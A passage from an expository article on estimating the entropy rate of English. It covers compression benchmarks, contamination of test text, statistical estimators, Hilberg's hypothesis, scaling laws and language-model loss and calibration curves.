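| durilca'kingsize | PPM | 127,784,888 | 1.02 |
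| cmix v21 | Context mixing | 108,244,767 | 0.87 |
| nncp v3.2 | Transformer | 107,261,318 | 0.86 |
| tufazip | Transformer | 105,388,353 | 0.84 |

A context-mixing program combines the probabilities from many predictors, giving more weight to those that have recently predicted well. This improves prediction because different predictors make their worst mistakes in different places, which is also why pooling helped Cover and King's players. A transformer is the type of neural network used in most large language models.

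The program tufazip took second place when its developer submitted it on 7 September 2026 (He 2026, *tufazip*). By 21 November, a dozen hybrid programs could beat its score, though none used a neural network alone (Downing 2026, *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*). The best bound for enwik9 is therefore below 0.84 bits per byte.

The Hutter Prize record is higher because entrants must use less than 10 gigabytes of memory and finish in about 50 hours. In Mahoney's timings, cmix v21 took about a week. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll won the prize in September 2024 with a total of 110,793,128 bytes, or 0.89 bits per byte. A newer submission, *cmix-obias*, is derived from their program. Its developers made the code 76% faster and used the time saved to run a larger neural network.

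These figures are not estimates for plain English. In *Analysis of dataset in the large text compression benchmark*, Mahoney (2006) pointed out that enwik9 is full of markup, tables, links and formatting codes, and that its entropy is unknown. Some of this material is very repetitive and compresses better than prose, while some, such as numbers in tables, may compress worse.

The figures are also averages over the whole text, which the program compresses while it is still learning. The same version of cmix compresses enwik8 to 1.17 bits per byte and enwik9 to 0.86, not counting the size of the decompression program. Since enwik8 is the first tenth of enwik9, the other nine tenths compress to about 0.83 bits per byte. Part of the difference comes from the counts and weights that the program has built up by then, though the later articles may also be easier to predict.

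### Counting the decoder

The size of the decompression program counts toward the total because an entrant could otherwise put the whole of enwik9 inside it and submit an empty archive. The Hutter Prize can also safely accept programs that are tuned to enwik9 and fail on every other input, since anything a program contains about the file adds to its size. For example, cmix-obias includes a small pretrained network whose weights add 23,002 bytes to the total.

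A code, with its program included, is unlikely to encode a text in far fewer bits than the text's true surprise. If it uses k fewer bits, it implies a probability for that text 2ᵏ times the true one. Because the implied probabilities add up to at most one, all such texts have a combined true probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for a saving of 20 bits. This limit holds even if the program is tuned, provided the programming language was fixed before the text was chosen and the program uses no outside data.

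Large language models do much worse under the same rule, because the model itself counts toward the compressed size. *LLMZip* (Valmeekam et al., 2023) used LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, to compress a cleaned extract from Wikipedia to about 0.71 bits per character. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) used the largest version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, to compress enwik9 to 8.3% of its size, or 0.66 bits per byte. Neither figure includes the size of the model.

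At two bytes per parameter, the full sum for Chinchilla is:

- model: 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 billion bytes
- compressed text: 0.083 × 1 billion bytes = 0.083 billion bytes
- total: 140.083 billion bytes, or about 1,121 bits for each byte of text

With the model included, the compressed file is 140 times as large as the original. Compared with tufazip, the model saves about 22 million bytes per gigabyte of text, so it would have to compress over 6,000 gigabytes of similar text to offset its own 140 gigabytes. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would reduce the model to 35 gigabytes, which is still 35 times the size of enwik9.

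He's program leaves most of the model out of the submission by having the decoder learn it again. Its transformer has 163 million parameters, which would take 326 million bytes at two bytes each, three times the program's whole score. The submission instead includes a starting model with 34 million parameters, reduced to 4.33 million bytes, or about one bit per parameter. The encoder copies this model's two trained layers into twelve and continues training them as it works through the file. The decoder makes the same updates to its own copy as it recovers the text, so the two networks stay identical and the submission doesn't need to include the final weights. According to Downing, compressing or decompressing the file this way takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 processors.

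An entropy estimate doesn't always need to include the size of the model or decoder. If a model is fixed before the test text exists, its cross-entropy on that text is an upper bound, however large the model is. The same decoder could also decode any amount of further text, so its size per character shrinks towards zero as the text grows. Brown and colleagues didn't count the size of their model, but their estimate of 1.75 bits per character is still a valid upper bound because they kept the test text, the Brown Corpus, out of the training data.

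A researcher can therefore either count every byte of the decoder or make sure the model has never seen the test text. The 0.71 and 0.66 figures meet neither condition. Both were measured on Wikipedia text, and both models had Wikipedia in their training data.

### Test text in the training data

A model that has memorised part of a test text predicts that part almost perfectly. This lowers its average bits per character but is not evidence of lower entropy. Suppose a model needs 0.80 bits per character for new text but only 0.10 for passages it has memorised. If 10% of the test text is memorised, its average is 0.73, which is not a valid upper bound if the true entropy is 0.75. A translation, a summary or a slightly edited copy in the training data can also lower the average, by helping the model predict details that a reader of the preceding text could not have known.

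This limits what we can conclude from *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025), which measured how well 52 open models predict five collections of text. One collection mixes books, web pages, code and scientific papers in several languages. On 1,024-token passages from this collection, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 2.822 bits per token, or 0.69 bits per byte, since a token covered 4.1 bytes on average. ByteDance's larger Seed-OSS-36B averaged 0.63 bits per byte.

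Yuan and colleagues took two of their other collections, FineWeb-Edu and FinePDFs, from public datasets used to train language models, so some of the models may well have trained on the same pages. The mixed collection carries a similar risk because developers collect the same sort of material for training. The figures are useful for comparing models but are weak evidence about the entropy. They also can't be compared directly with Shannon's bits per character, because the mixed collection includes code and other languages, and a Chinese character takes three bytes.

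The researchers also found that training a model to act as an assistant made it worse at predicting ordinary text, so the lowest bounds come from base models, which have only learned to predict text. Changing a model's confidence made its predictions worse too. Qwen3-8B needed 2.87 bits per token with its original probabilities, 3.17 when the researchers made them more extreme, and 3.05 when they made them more even.

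Testing a model on text written after its training ended avoids the memorisation problem. For this reason, Lavreniuk and colleagues' 0.72 bits per character for Ukrainian news is a sounder upper bound than the figures for contaminated text, some of which are lower. A contest could likewise score entrants on Wikipedia edits made after the submission deadline. Enwik9 dates from 2006, so it can test a web-trained model fairly only if the model's size counts towards the compressed size.

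A recent publication date doesn't always mean that a text was absent from the training data. A new edition of an old novel may have been online for years, and a news site may reprint an agency report that appeared elsewhere before the cutoff. Some new text is machine-written. One of the collections that Yuan and colleagues used consists of code generated by GPT-4o and a Llama model. A low loss on this collection gives an upper bound on the entropy of that generated code, but not of code that people write.

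The bound is still valid if the model learned relevant facts before the text was written. A model that has read about a politician's career may predict a new article about them better than a reader who has seen only the article's opening. The bound then applies to the entropy given both the opening and that background knowledge, which can be lower than the entropy given the opening alone.

### Estimates without a trained predictor

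Some methods estimate entropy directly from the statistics of a text. They need no training data, so contamination can't affect them, but they have other problems.

Match-length methods measure how far a text repeats itself. If the entropy rate is H bits per character, a typical string of l characters has a probability of about 2⁻ᴴˡ, so it recurs about once every 2ᴴˡ characters. A search through the previous n characters will therefore find matches of up to about log₂ n ÷ H characters. Turning this round gives the estimate:

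H ≈ log₂ n ÷ average match length

For example, if the search covers a million characters and the average match is 12 characters long, the estimate is 19.9 ÷ 12, or 1.66 bits per character. Kontoyiannis used this method for the Jane Austen sentences.

The formula is exact only as the text length n goes to infinity, and the estimate converges slowly because match lengths grow with the logarithm of n. At 1.66 bits per character, doubling the text lengthens the average match by only 0.6 characters. The method also misses regularities that don't repeat word for word, such as a paraphrase, which a reader may find easy to predict but which produces no long match. This makes the estimate too high. Repeated quotations and standard phrases produce very long matches, which can make the estimate too low in a short text. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the entropy.

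*Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* uses word counts instead. For each sequence of, for example, three words in a text, the method collects the words that follow it and estimates their entropy. It then averages these estimates, weighting each by how often its sequence occurs. With exact probabilities, this would give the entropy of a word given the three before it, which is at or above the entropy rate.

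With limited data, the simplest version of this calculation gives results that are too low. If a three-word sequence occurs once in the sample, only one word follows it there, so the estimated entropy of the next word is zero, even if hundreds of other words could have followed.

A random text shows how large the error can be. Suppose each word in a text of 1.2 million words is drawn independently from 47,000 equally likely words. The true entropy is log₂ 47,000, or 15.5 bits per word, and knowing the previous word doesn't reduce it. But each word occurs only about 26 times, so at most about 26 different words can follow it in the sample. The simple estimate given one previous word therefore can't be much above log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, and it misses more than two thirds of the true entropy because the sample is too small.

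These are the dimensions of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text with about 1.2 million words, 47,000 of them distinct. The researchers used a better estimator that corrects for part of the bias. In the worst case, with S possible states, it needs somewhat more than S²/ln S observations, compared with S² for the simple version. For 47,000 words and one word of context, that is still about 200 million observations. They also applied it to Google's One Billion Words collection, which has about 740 million words, 2.4 million of them distinct. The results, in bits per word, were:

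| Previous words known | Penn Treebank | One Billion Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.62 | 10.85 |
| 1 | 6.68 | 7.52 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 5.52 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 3.46 |

The best language models at the time needed 5.96 bits per word on the Penn Treebank and 4.55 on One Billion Words. The researchers concluded that these models were at least 4.4 bits per word above the limit on the Penn Treebank, and about one bit above it on One Billion Words.

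The figure of 1.50 bits can't be right. It would mean that, given the three previous words, the next word is on average as uncertain as a choice among fewer than three equally likely words. At 5.5 characters per word, including the space, it comes to 0.27 bits per character, less than half of Shannon's lower bound, which came from a player who could see 100 letters. The two collections give almost the same result when no previous words are known, but differ by nearly 2 bits when three are. Most of that gap is more likely due to the collections' sizes than to their different texts, since one has about 600 times as many words as the other.

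The estimate of 3.46 bits for the larger collection is probably too low as well. The researchers checked their results by repeating the calculation on smaller parts of the collection. Coming within 0.1 bits of the final estimate took 0.04% of the words with no context, 10% with one previous word, and 54% with two. An estimate that is still changing after half the data has been used may well keep rising with more data. The researchers reported no such check for three previous words.

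They also resampled the data 100 times. The estimates varied by less than 0.001 bits for One Billion Words and by only 0.012 bits for Penn Treebank, whose estimate was 1.50. Resampling measures random variation but not bias. Sequences missing from the collection are also missing from every resample, so all 100 estimates can agree closely and still be too low.

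## Theories of whether the entropy rate levels off or falls to zero

Experiments and compression programs measure uncertainty after a limited amount of context. Getting from there to the entropy rate requires an assumption about how uncertainty falls as context grows. A common one is

H(n) = h + c·n^(−γ)

Here H(n) is an ideal predictor's average uncertainty about the next character after n characters of context, and h is the entropy rate. The constant c sets how much of the uncertainty more context can remove, and γ sets how fast that part shrinks as the context grows. Uncertainty levels off if h is positive, but if h is zero it keeps falling, and a long enough context would make the next character almost certain.

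The two cases are hard to tell apart using only short contexts. The table compares two hypothetical curves, in bits per character. Both pass through 2.0 bits at 10 characters of context and 1.3 at 100, roughly matching Shannon's upper bounds.

| Characters of context | h = 0, γ = 0.19 | h = 0.6, γ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 30 | 1.63 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
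| 1,000,000 | 0.23 | 0.64 |

Between 10 and 100 characters, the curves never differ by more than about 0.02 bits, while Shannon's bounds fluctuated by several tenths of a bit. Measurements at 10,000 characters would distinguish these two curves, but a curve with a smaller positive h could still stay close to the first one up to that length. Tanaka-Ishii notes that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so a trend in the data may reflect the limited length of the texts rather than the long-run behaviour of language.

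### Hilberg's square root

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a curve with h = 0 is a straight line, and one with positive h gradually flattens. When Hilberg replotted Shannon's results this way in 1990, about a dozen points lay close to a straight line. He proposed that uncertainty falls as 1/√n, so h is zero and γ is 1/2. The total entropy of a text would then grow as the square root of its length, and a text four times as long would contain only twice as much information.

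The 1/√n law fits Shannon's data only loosely. Under the law, uncertainty should fall by a factor of 3.2 between 10 and 100 characters, but Shannon's upper bound fell only from about 2 bits to 1.3. Starting from 1.3 bits at 100 characters, the law gives 0.13 bits at 10,000. Scheibner and colleagues found that language models' losses on web pages were still falling at 10,000 characters, which is consistent with an entropy rate of zero, but they were falling much more slowly than short-range data suggest.

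Ebeling and Pöschel (1994), in *Entropy and Long range correlations in literary English*, looked for the square-root law by counting strings in *Moby Dick* and Grimm's *Tales*. For strings of n characters, with n up to about 25, they put the total entropy at roughly 4.5√n + 8.5 bits. They assumed that h was between 0.01 and 0.1 but left it out of the formula because they had too little data to estimate it, so the fit isn't evidence that h is zero.

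There was far too little data to estimate these entropies by counting alone. Dębowski writes in *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* that estimating an entropy of B bits this way takes a sample of about 2ᴮ characters. The formula gives an entropy of 31 bits for strings of 25 characters, which would require about 2 billion characters, but *Moby Dick* has only 1.2 million. Ebeling and Pöschel used a correction for text length to compensate. Dębowski also reports a fit from Ebeling's group in which h is about 0.4 bits, again for strings of no more than 30 characters.

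### What zero entropy per character would mean

If h were zero and text were stationary, an infinitely long preceding text would determine the next character. *Excess entropy in natural language* calls this assumption unrealistic, then adds, "But we may be wrong." Ebeling and Pöschel's formula illustrates how strong this assumption is. Extended to all of *Moby Dick*, it gives 4,876 bits, so an ideal compressor could store the novel in about 610 bytes, roughly the size of a paragraph.

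Even if the entropy rate were zero, no actual text would be fully predictable, because H(n) would still be positive at every finite length. The total information in a text would also keep growing with its length. In the table, the curve with h = 0 is still at 0.23 bits after a million characters, which is longer than most novels.

Dębowski's later work uses a weaker version of Hilberg's hypothesis that doesn't require h to be zero. Suppose the total entropy of a block of n characters is

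B(n) = h·n + c·n^b, with b between 0 and 1

The information that one block of length n gives about the next block of the same length is 2B(n) − B(2n), where B(n) is the block entropy. The terms containing the entropy rate h cancel, which leaves a quantity proportional to n^b. The weaker hypothesis is that this shared information grows as a power of the block length. It could be true whether or not h is zero, so evidence for it doesn't determine the value of h.

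It does rule out some simple models of language. If a source has k hidden states, two neighbouring blocks of text can share at most log k of information, however long they are. If a source has a fixed number of adjustable parameters, the information shared by the blocks grows only as the logarithm of their length.

Hilberg's hypothesis is difficult to test with compression programs because a program's own learning can look like a property of the text. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) describes results from two compression codes. With the Lempel–Ziv code, which exploits repeated strings, estimated shared information grew roughly as a power law for both natural language and a simple source with few parameters. With the other code, it grew as a power law for language and logarithmically for the simple source, as the hypothesis predicts.

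### From word counts to scaling laws

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives the power law in entropy from word frequencies, and then derives a scaling law for language models from it. The argument connects four regularities:

- **Zipf's law:** the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to k^(−1/b).
- **Heaps' law:** a text of t words contains a number of different words proportional to t^b.
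- **Hilberg's hypothesis:** the entropy of t words is h·t plus a term proportional to t^b.
- **Neural scaling:** after training on t words, a model's loss exceeds h by an amount proportional to t^(b−1).

An artificial source called the Santa Fe process follows all four. Each token is a statement about a numbered fact, such as "fact 7 is true". A series of coin tosses, made once and for all, decides which facts are true. Dębowski calls this list the knowledge, and the order in which the facts come up the narration. In the simplest version, the source picks each fact independently at random, but picks some facts far more often than others, as in Zipf's law.

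A reader who meets fact 7 for the first time can't predict whether it is true, so the statement carries 1 bit of surprise on top of the choice of fact. Later statements about fact 7 must agree with the first, so they carry no such extra bit. However much the reader has read, the choice of the next fact remains uncertain. Therefore:

entropy of t statements = t × entropy of choosing a fact + expected number of different facts mentioned

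The first term grows in proportion to t and gives the entropy rate h. By Heaps' law, the second term grows as t^b. Suppose b is 0.8 and the number of different facts is exactly t^0.8. After 1,000 statements, the next one concerns a new fact about 20% of the time, so the reader's uncertainty is 0.20 bits above h. After a million statements, it is 0.05 bits above h. The excess over h shrinks as a power law, so the uncertainty levels off at h, which is positive.

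A language model trained on the first t statements learns only the facts they mention. On later text, its loss exceeds h by an amount proportional to t^(−0.2), so halving this excess takes 32 times as much training data.

Each step of the derivation needs its own assumptions. Deriving Heaps' law from Zipf's law requires that mentions of the same fact do not cluster too strongly. The step to Hilberg's hypothesis is the hardest to justify for real language, because it works only if each new item adds some new randomness, as the coin tosses do. Dębowski suggests that the arbitrary shapes of words may play this role but leaves the proof for later work.

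The last step applies to almost any source, but it only limits how fast the loss can fall. It also implies that loss should fall at least as fast with more parameters as with more data, but in experiments it has fallen more slowly with more parameters. Dębowski suggests that larger models may store less information in each parameter.

The best empirical support for b ≈ 0.8 comes from PPM compression, which gave similar values for gigabyte-sized collections in different languages. Given the Lempel–Ziv result, though, part of this exponent may come from how PPM learns.

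### Predicting the scaling exponent from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two properties of text to predict how fast loss falls as training data grows. The first, γ, is the rate at which uncertainty falls as context grows. The second, β, describes how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. For tokens n apart, its strength is proportional to n^(−β).

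A model trained on P tokens has to pick out these correlations from chance fluctuations of about 1/√P. It can therefore use context only up to the distance at which n^(−β) falls to that level, which is proportional to P^(1/(2β)). If β is 0.9, a hundred times as much data makes the usable context about 13 times longer. Putting this distance into the formula for H(n) gives

loss − h ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The researchers estimated β by counting pairs of tokens. Longer strings are too rare to count, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained models at short contexts, where more training data no longer made much difference. They used TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

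| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| WikiText | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

By these exponents, ten times as much data removes about 35% of the loss above h on TinyStories and about 28% on WikiText.

To test the predictions, Cagnetta and colleagues trained models from scratch on increasing amounts of each text. On logarithmic axes, the measured losses fell with slopes close to those predicted. When they rescaled the losses at different context lengths using γ and β, the curves approximately coincided. They had not fitted either exponent to the training results, so the agreement supports the theory.

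Even with the most training data, the usable context in the test was only a few tens of tokens, while current models can process more than 100,000. On WikiText, correlations weaken in two stages with different slopes, and the researchers used only the first stage. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within its usable context. The researchers checked this assumption on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens, and it held.

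The agreement is weak evidence about h. In the rescaled plots, the researchers multiplied the whole loss by n^γ without subtracting a floor, which is exact only if h is zero. This matters because γ depends on h. The two curves in the table at the start of this section are almost identical between 10 and 100 characters, but γ is 0.19 for one and 0.30 for the other. With β at 0.9, the predicted data exponents would be 0.10 and 0.17.

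Allowing a positive floor also leads to much larger values of γ on real data. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) treats each document as the product of its own variant of a random grammar. As the reader gradually works out the variant, uncertainty falls towards the level it would have if the grammar were known. Fitting this model to the curves of Scheibner and colleagues gave floors of 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character for web pages, 0.69 for Wikipedia and 1.20 for poetry. The corresponding γ values were between 0.64 and 0.91, about two to three times those of Cagnetta and colleagues, though the texts and context lengths also differ.

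These floors are not strong evidence that h is positive. De Giuli read the data off published graphs by hand and manually adjusted some of the fits. For two of the four language models tested on web pages, the loss was still falling over the last fivefold increase in context, even though the fitted curve had nearly levelled off over that range.

### Semantic trees

Zhong and colleagues try to calculate the entropy rate from how a text divides into units of meaning. In their model, a reader divides a text into up to K chunks, then divides each chunk in the same way down to single tokens, forming a tree with the whole text at the top. The model divides each chunk by placing K − 1 dividers at random, with every arrangement equally likely. If all the dividers fall at the ends of a chunk, the chunk stays whole.

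For example, a text of three tokens with K = 2 has a single divider with four possible positions, which gives an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Two of these positions leave the text whole. The other two produce a chunk of two tokens, whose own divider has three possible positions and adds 1.10 nats. The total is 1.39 + ½ × 1.10 = 1.94 nats, or 0.65 nats per token. For long texts, the entropy per token approaches a constant that depends only on K and is about 2.5 nats for K = 4.

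To choose K, the researchers had language models divide real texts into coherent chunks and compared the chunk sizes with those of the random model. The best value was 2 for machine-written children's stories, 3 for human-written ones, 4 for the Reddit stories and 6 for modern poetry. For the Reddit stories, the predicted 2.5 nats per token is close to the 2.56 they measured with Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model. The predictions were also close for the other three collections. The researchers chose K from chunk sizes rather than losses, so this agreement was not guaranteed.

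The two figures measure different things, however. A tree records where a text divides but not which words it contains. If the text determines its tree, then

entropy of the text = entropy of the tree + entropy of the words given the tree

If the tree accounts for 2.5 of the 2.56 nats, only 0.06 nats per token remain for the choice of words. That is a perplexity of 1.06, which would mean that anyone who knew the tree could predict nearly every word. More likely, the trees of real texts are more predictable than random ones, in which case their entropy is below 2.5 nats and the close match is partly a coincidence.

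Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explicitly include word choice, syntax or knowledge of the world, and that the entropy can be sensitive to how the smallest chunks divide. They describe the tree as a major component of the uncertainty in language. In a conference abstract, they go further and propose to explain Shannon's rate "from first principles".

The prediction also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose another tokenizer cut the same stories into tokens half as long. The relative sizes of the larger chunks would hardly change, so K would probably still be 4 and the model would still predict 2.5 nats per token. The predicted entropy per character would then double, although the text would be the same.

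The model can't be used to test whether the entropy rate h is zero, because its splitting rule always makes a long text's entropy proportional to its length. The Reddit stories don't provide a clear test either, because at their lengths of about 100 to 2,500 tokens, a slow decline in uncertainty is hard to distinguish from a constant rate.

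## Language models scored at growing context lengths

The participants in Shannon's experiment saw at most 100 letters before each guess, too few to show whether uncertainty levels off. Language models can use thousands of letters, and Scheibner and colleagues used them to extend the experiment to contexts about a hundred times longer.

### Four models and nine collections of text

The four models were OLMo 2 1B from the Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.2 1B from Meta, Qwen3 8B from Alibaba, and DCLM 1.7B, which the researchers trained themselves on at least a hundred times less data than the others. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The nine collections of text contained web pages from C4, ordinary and Simple English Wikipedia, BBC news, stories, summaries and analyses of stories, and two sets of poems.

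For the main comparison, each model predicted every token in 30,000 C4 passages, given all the tokens before it in the passage. To make the passages, the researchers kept only pages containing only a set of 93 common characters, cut a random 0 to 100 characters from the start of each, and took the first 4,096 tokens of what remained, or 2,048 for DCLM. They left out shorter pages. They then averaged the surprise at each position over all the passages to get the loss at each context length.

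The researchers converted context length and loss from tokens to characters, using each model's average token length. For OLMo on C4, 1,000 tokens of context count as 4,790 characters.

### The curves for web pages and poems

With 100 characters of context, the language models' losses on web pages were between Shannon's bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. They fell slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau, so they don't rule out Hilberg's idea that the entropy rate is zero.

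Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four curves almost coincide. DCLM's loss is somewhat higher and falls a little more slowly. The other three models were developed separately, so their agreement suggests that the curve mostly reflects the text. But all four are transformers trained largely on web pages, so they may miss the same structure in the text.

Below 100 characters, the models disagree much more. A hundred characters is about 21 tokens, or 0.5% of a 4,096-token passage, so a model can do well in training without predicting the opening well. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that modest models trained with 8 tokens of context predicted the first few tokens of a passage better than the largest models trained with 1,024. Losses at short contexts are therefore loose upper bounds on the entropy.

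This makes the slope harder to interpret, because part of the decline may come from a shrinking KL divergence. For example, a model that has seen few contracts may learn their conventions from the first page of one, whereas an ideal predictor would recognise a contract from its title and already know the conventions.

Context length is also tied to position on the page, because every C4 passage starts near the top. The loss at 10,000 characters therefore always comes from text far down the page, which may be easier to predict for reasons other than the longer context. For instance, long pages may end in lists of comments or links.

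Scoring the same tokens with different amounts of context avoids the problem of position. *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) did this for GPT-J, an older open model, on 20,672 tokens of fiction, European Parliament text and an online manual. For most kinds of word, the loss stabilised at 16 to 64 tokens of context, but names kept getting easier to predict. They were the hardest words to predict from a short context and became easier than common nouns from 162 tokens on, as one would expect if a long context helps mainly by showing which people and places a text is about.

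Scheibner and colleagues used OLMo to compare 83,360 passages from Wikipedia with 6,220 from a collection of poetry. The loss on Wikipedia kept falling, though more slowly than on C4. On poetry it was much higher and seemed to reach a real plateau.

The plateau in the loss does not establish that the entropy of poetry levels off too. The poetry passages were 2,048 tokens long, or about 8,000 characters, and few poems are that long. Many passages probably contain several poems, and one poem may not help much in predicting the next. A model trained on little verse could also miss long-range structure in it, so its loss would level off even if the entropy did not. The high loss isn't limited to small models, since Zhong and colleagues obtained their high figure for poetry with a model of 70 billion parameters.

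### Near-certain tokens

For each token, Scheibner and colleagues calculated the entropy of the probabilities that OLMo assigned before seeing it. As the context grew, more tokens had an entropy close to zero, meaning that OLMo was almost certain what came next, and the entropy of the remaining tokens slowly fell. The two effects contributed about equally to the decline in the average.

Repetition seems a more likely source of the near-certain tokens than spelling or grammar, because the group appeared only at long contexts and the rules of spelling and grammar work over short distances. Once a page has given someone's full name or a product's model number several times, the first token of the next mention may be enough to predict the rest.

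Memorisation could have the same effect. A short extract may match many pages in a model's training data, but a few thousand characters can identify a single page, and a model that has memorised that page can reproduce the rest. C4 is an old public collection, and the training data for DCLM was a filtered part of it. The researchers report that losses kept falling as context grew across their collections, including the time-stamped BBC articles, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole decline, though it may make the C4 curve steeper.

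### A check that uses no language model

If distant parts of a text are related, simple counts should show it. Scheibner and colleagues counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a distance of d characters and calculated the mutual information:

I(d) = Σ Q(c, c′) log₂ [Q(c, c′) / (Q(c) Q(c′))]

Here Q(c, c′) is the share of pairs at that distance that consist of c followed by c′, and Q(c) is the overall frequency of c. I(d) is the average number of bits of information that one character gives about the other. If the two characters are independent, Q(c, c′) equals Q(c) × Q(c′), so every logarithm is zero and so is the sum.

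Small samples inflate this figure because chance differences in the counts look like real relationships. The error is roughly the number of possible pairs divided by the number of pairs counted. With 93 characters there are 8,649 possible pairs, and the researchers counted about a billion pairs, so the error is around 0.00001 bits.

Mutual information fell steeply over the first 5 to 10 characters, but a small amount remained at distances of thousands of characters. On C4 it declined roughly as d^(−0.12), where d is the distance in characters, so a tenfold increase in distance removed only about a quarter of it. On Wikipedia it was smaller and dropped more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters. This matches the loss curves, which fall faster on C4 than on Wikipedia at long contexts.

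The counts confirm that the text itself has long-range structure, but they don't show that one character directly affects another thousands of characters later. For example, a price list has many digits throughout, so finding a digit near the top makes a digit near the bottom more likely because both belong to a price list.

Scheibner and colleagues suggest that the loss curves might have a similar explanation to the one in De Giuli's theory, with a predictor gradually inferring hidden properties of the text, such as its topic and style. They think the entropy remaining once these properties are known would have to be less than half a bit per character, because the curves show no plateau. De Giuli's fits put it at about 0.7 bits or more. The data don't extend far enough to decide between the two.

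Better models would probably change the curves as well. During DCLM's training, its loss at short contexts soon neared its final value, but its loss at long contexts fell much more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had reported the same order of learning. More training would therefore probably steepen the curve. All four models are also small by current standards. Each point on the curves is only an upper bound on the entropy, so extending a curve to unlimited context would extrapolate the model's error along with the entropy.

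### Comparing a model's uncertainty with its surprise

The entropy of a model's own probabilities measures how uncertain the model is before the next token appears. On average, this entropy equals the loss for a perfect model, but it can be higher or lower than the loss for an imperfect one. The table gives values in bits per toss for three models of the coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

| Model's probability of heads | Model's own entropy | Loss |
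|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.68 |

The model that assigns 70% is underconfident, so its entropy is above its loss. The one that assigns 99% is overconfident, and its entropy is far below its loss.

Of the four language models, only Qwen3 had an entropy consistently lower than its loss. This means it was overconfident, although its loss was about as low as that of the others. One possible cause is the additional training that turned Qwen3 into an assistant, but the researchers describe similar training for Llama, which showed no such gap. Qwen3's loss is still a valid upper bound on the entropy of the text, but its entropy isn't a bound, so treating it as an estimate for English would be a mistake.

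A short calculation shows what agreement between the two quantities means. Suppose we raise all of a model's probabilities q to the power β and rescale them to add up to one. Values of β above 1 make the model more confident and values below 1 make it less so. The new loss, in nats, is

loss(β) = −β × average of ln q(actual token) + average of ln Σ q^β

and its slope at β = 1 is

slope = loss − model's own entropy

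For Qwen3 the slope is positive, so making its probabilities slightly more even would lower its loss. When loss and entropy are equal, the slope is zero, and a model's overall level of confidence is right for the text. Such a model may still predict badly, like the predictor that gives every digit of π a probability of one tenth.

### When models continue their own text

Scheibner and colleagues always gave the models human text as context. A stricter test measures a model's entropy as it continues its own text. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, but that the entropy of its own long texts corresponded to a perplexity of 61.2, a difference of about 1.4 bits per prediction.

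Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the test on base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a programming solution, and then continued it. The loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly from token to token, while the entropy on the models' own continuations kept rising.

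Cao and colleagues attribute the rise to accumulating errors. A model occasionally picks an odd word and must then continue from a context unlike anything people write, where its predictions are less certain and it is more likely to pick another odd word. On ordinary text, the researchers found that the gap typically scales with model size to the power of −0.05, so a model 100 times larger has a gap only about a fifth smaller. On code, the exponent is about −0.3, and the same increase in size shrinks the gap by three quarters.

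A perfect model would pass this test, so these models are not perfect. The test doesn't show how far their loss is above the entropy of human text, because small errors can build up. Cao and colleagues cite a worst-case result that a model with a KL divergence of ε can have a gap of about ε + √(εt) after t tokens. With a KL divergence of 0.001 nats per token, the gap could reach about 1 nat after 1,000 tokens.

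Passing the test doesn't show that a model is close to perfect either, because a model can pass by becoming a worse predictor of human writing. Cao and colleagues could close the gap by making a model favour likely tokens more strongly, but this raised its loss on human text. Training models to follow instructions also lowered their entropy and raised their loss, and the largest models ended up with too little entropy.

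### The entropy of text written by models

Several studies have found that model-written text has lower entropy than human text, but their methods are rough. In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026), Hadad, Loru and colleagues compressed passages of about 480 words with gzip. Text from six models compressed better than human text on average. Beyond about 20 sentences, the model text became more compressible with length, while the compressibility of human text stayed level.

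*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a less consistent result from 200 samples. GPT-2 predicted the machine text better, with an average perplexity of 30.2 compared with 40.0 for human text. But gzip compressed the machine text less, to 58.7% of its original size compared with 54.1% for the human text. The paper's explanation is that models choose likely continuations but use a wider vocabulary. Gzip detects little besides repeated strings and uneven letter frequencies, and 54.1% is still 4.3 bits per byte, several times the entropy of English, so its results are weak evidence about small differences in entropy.

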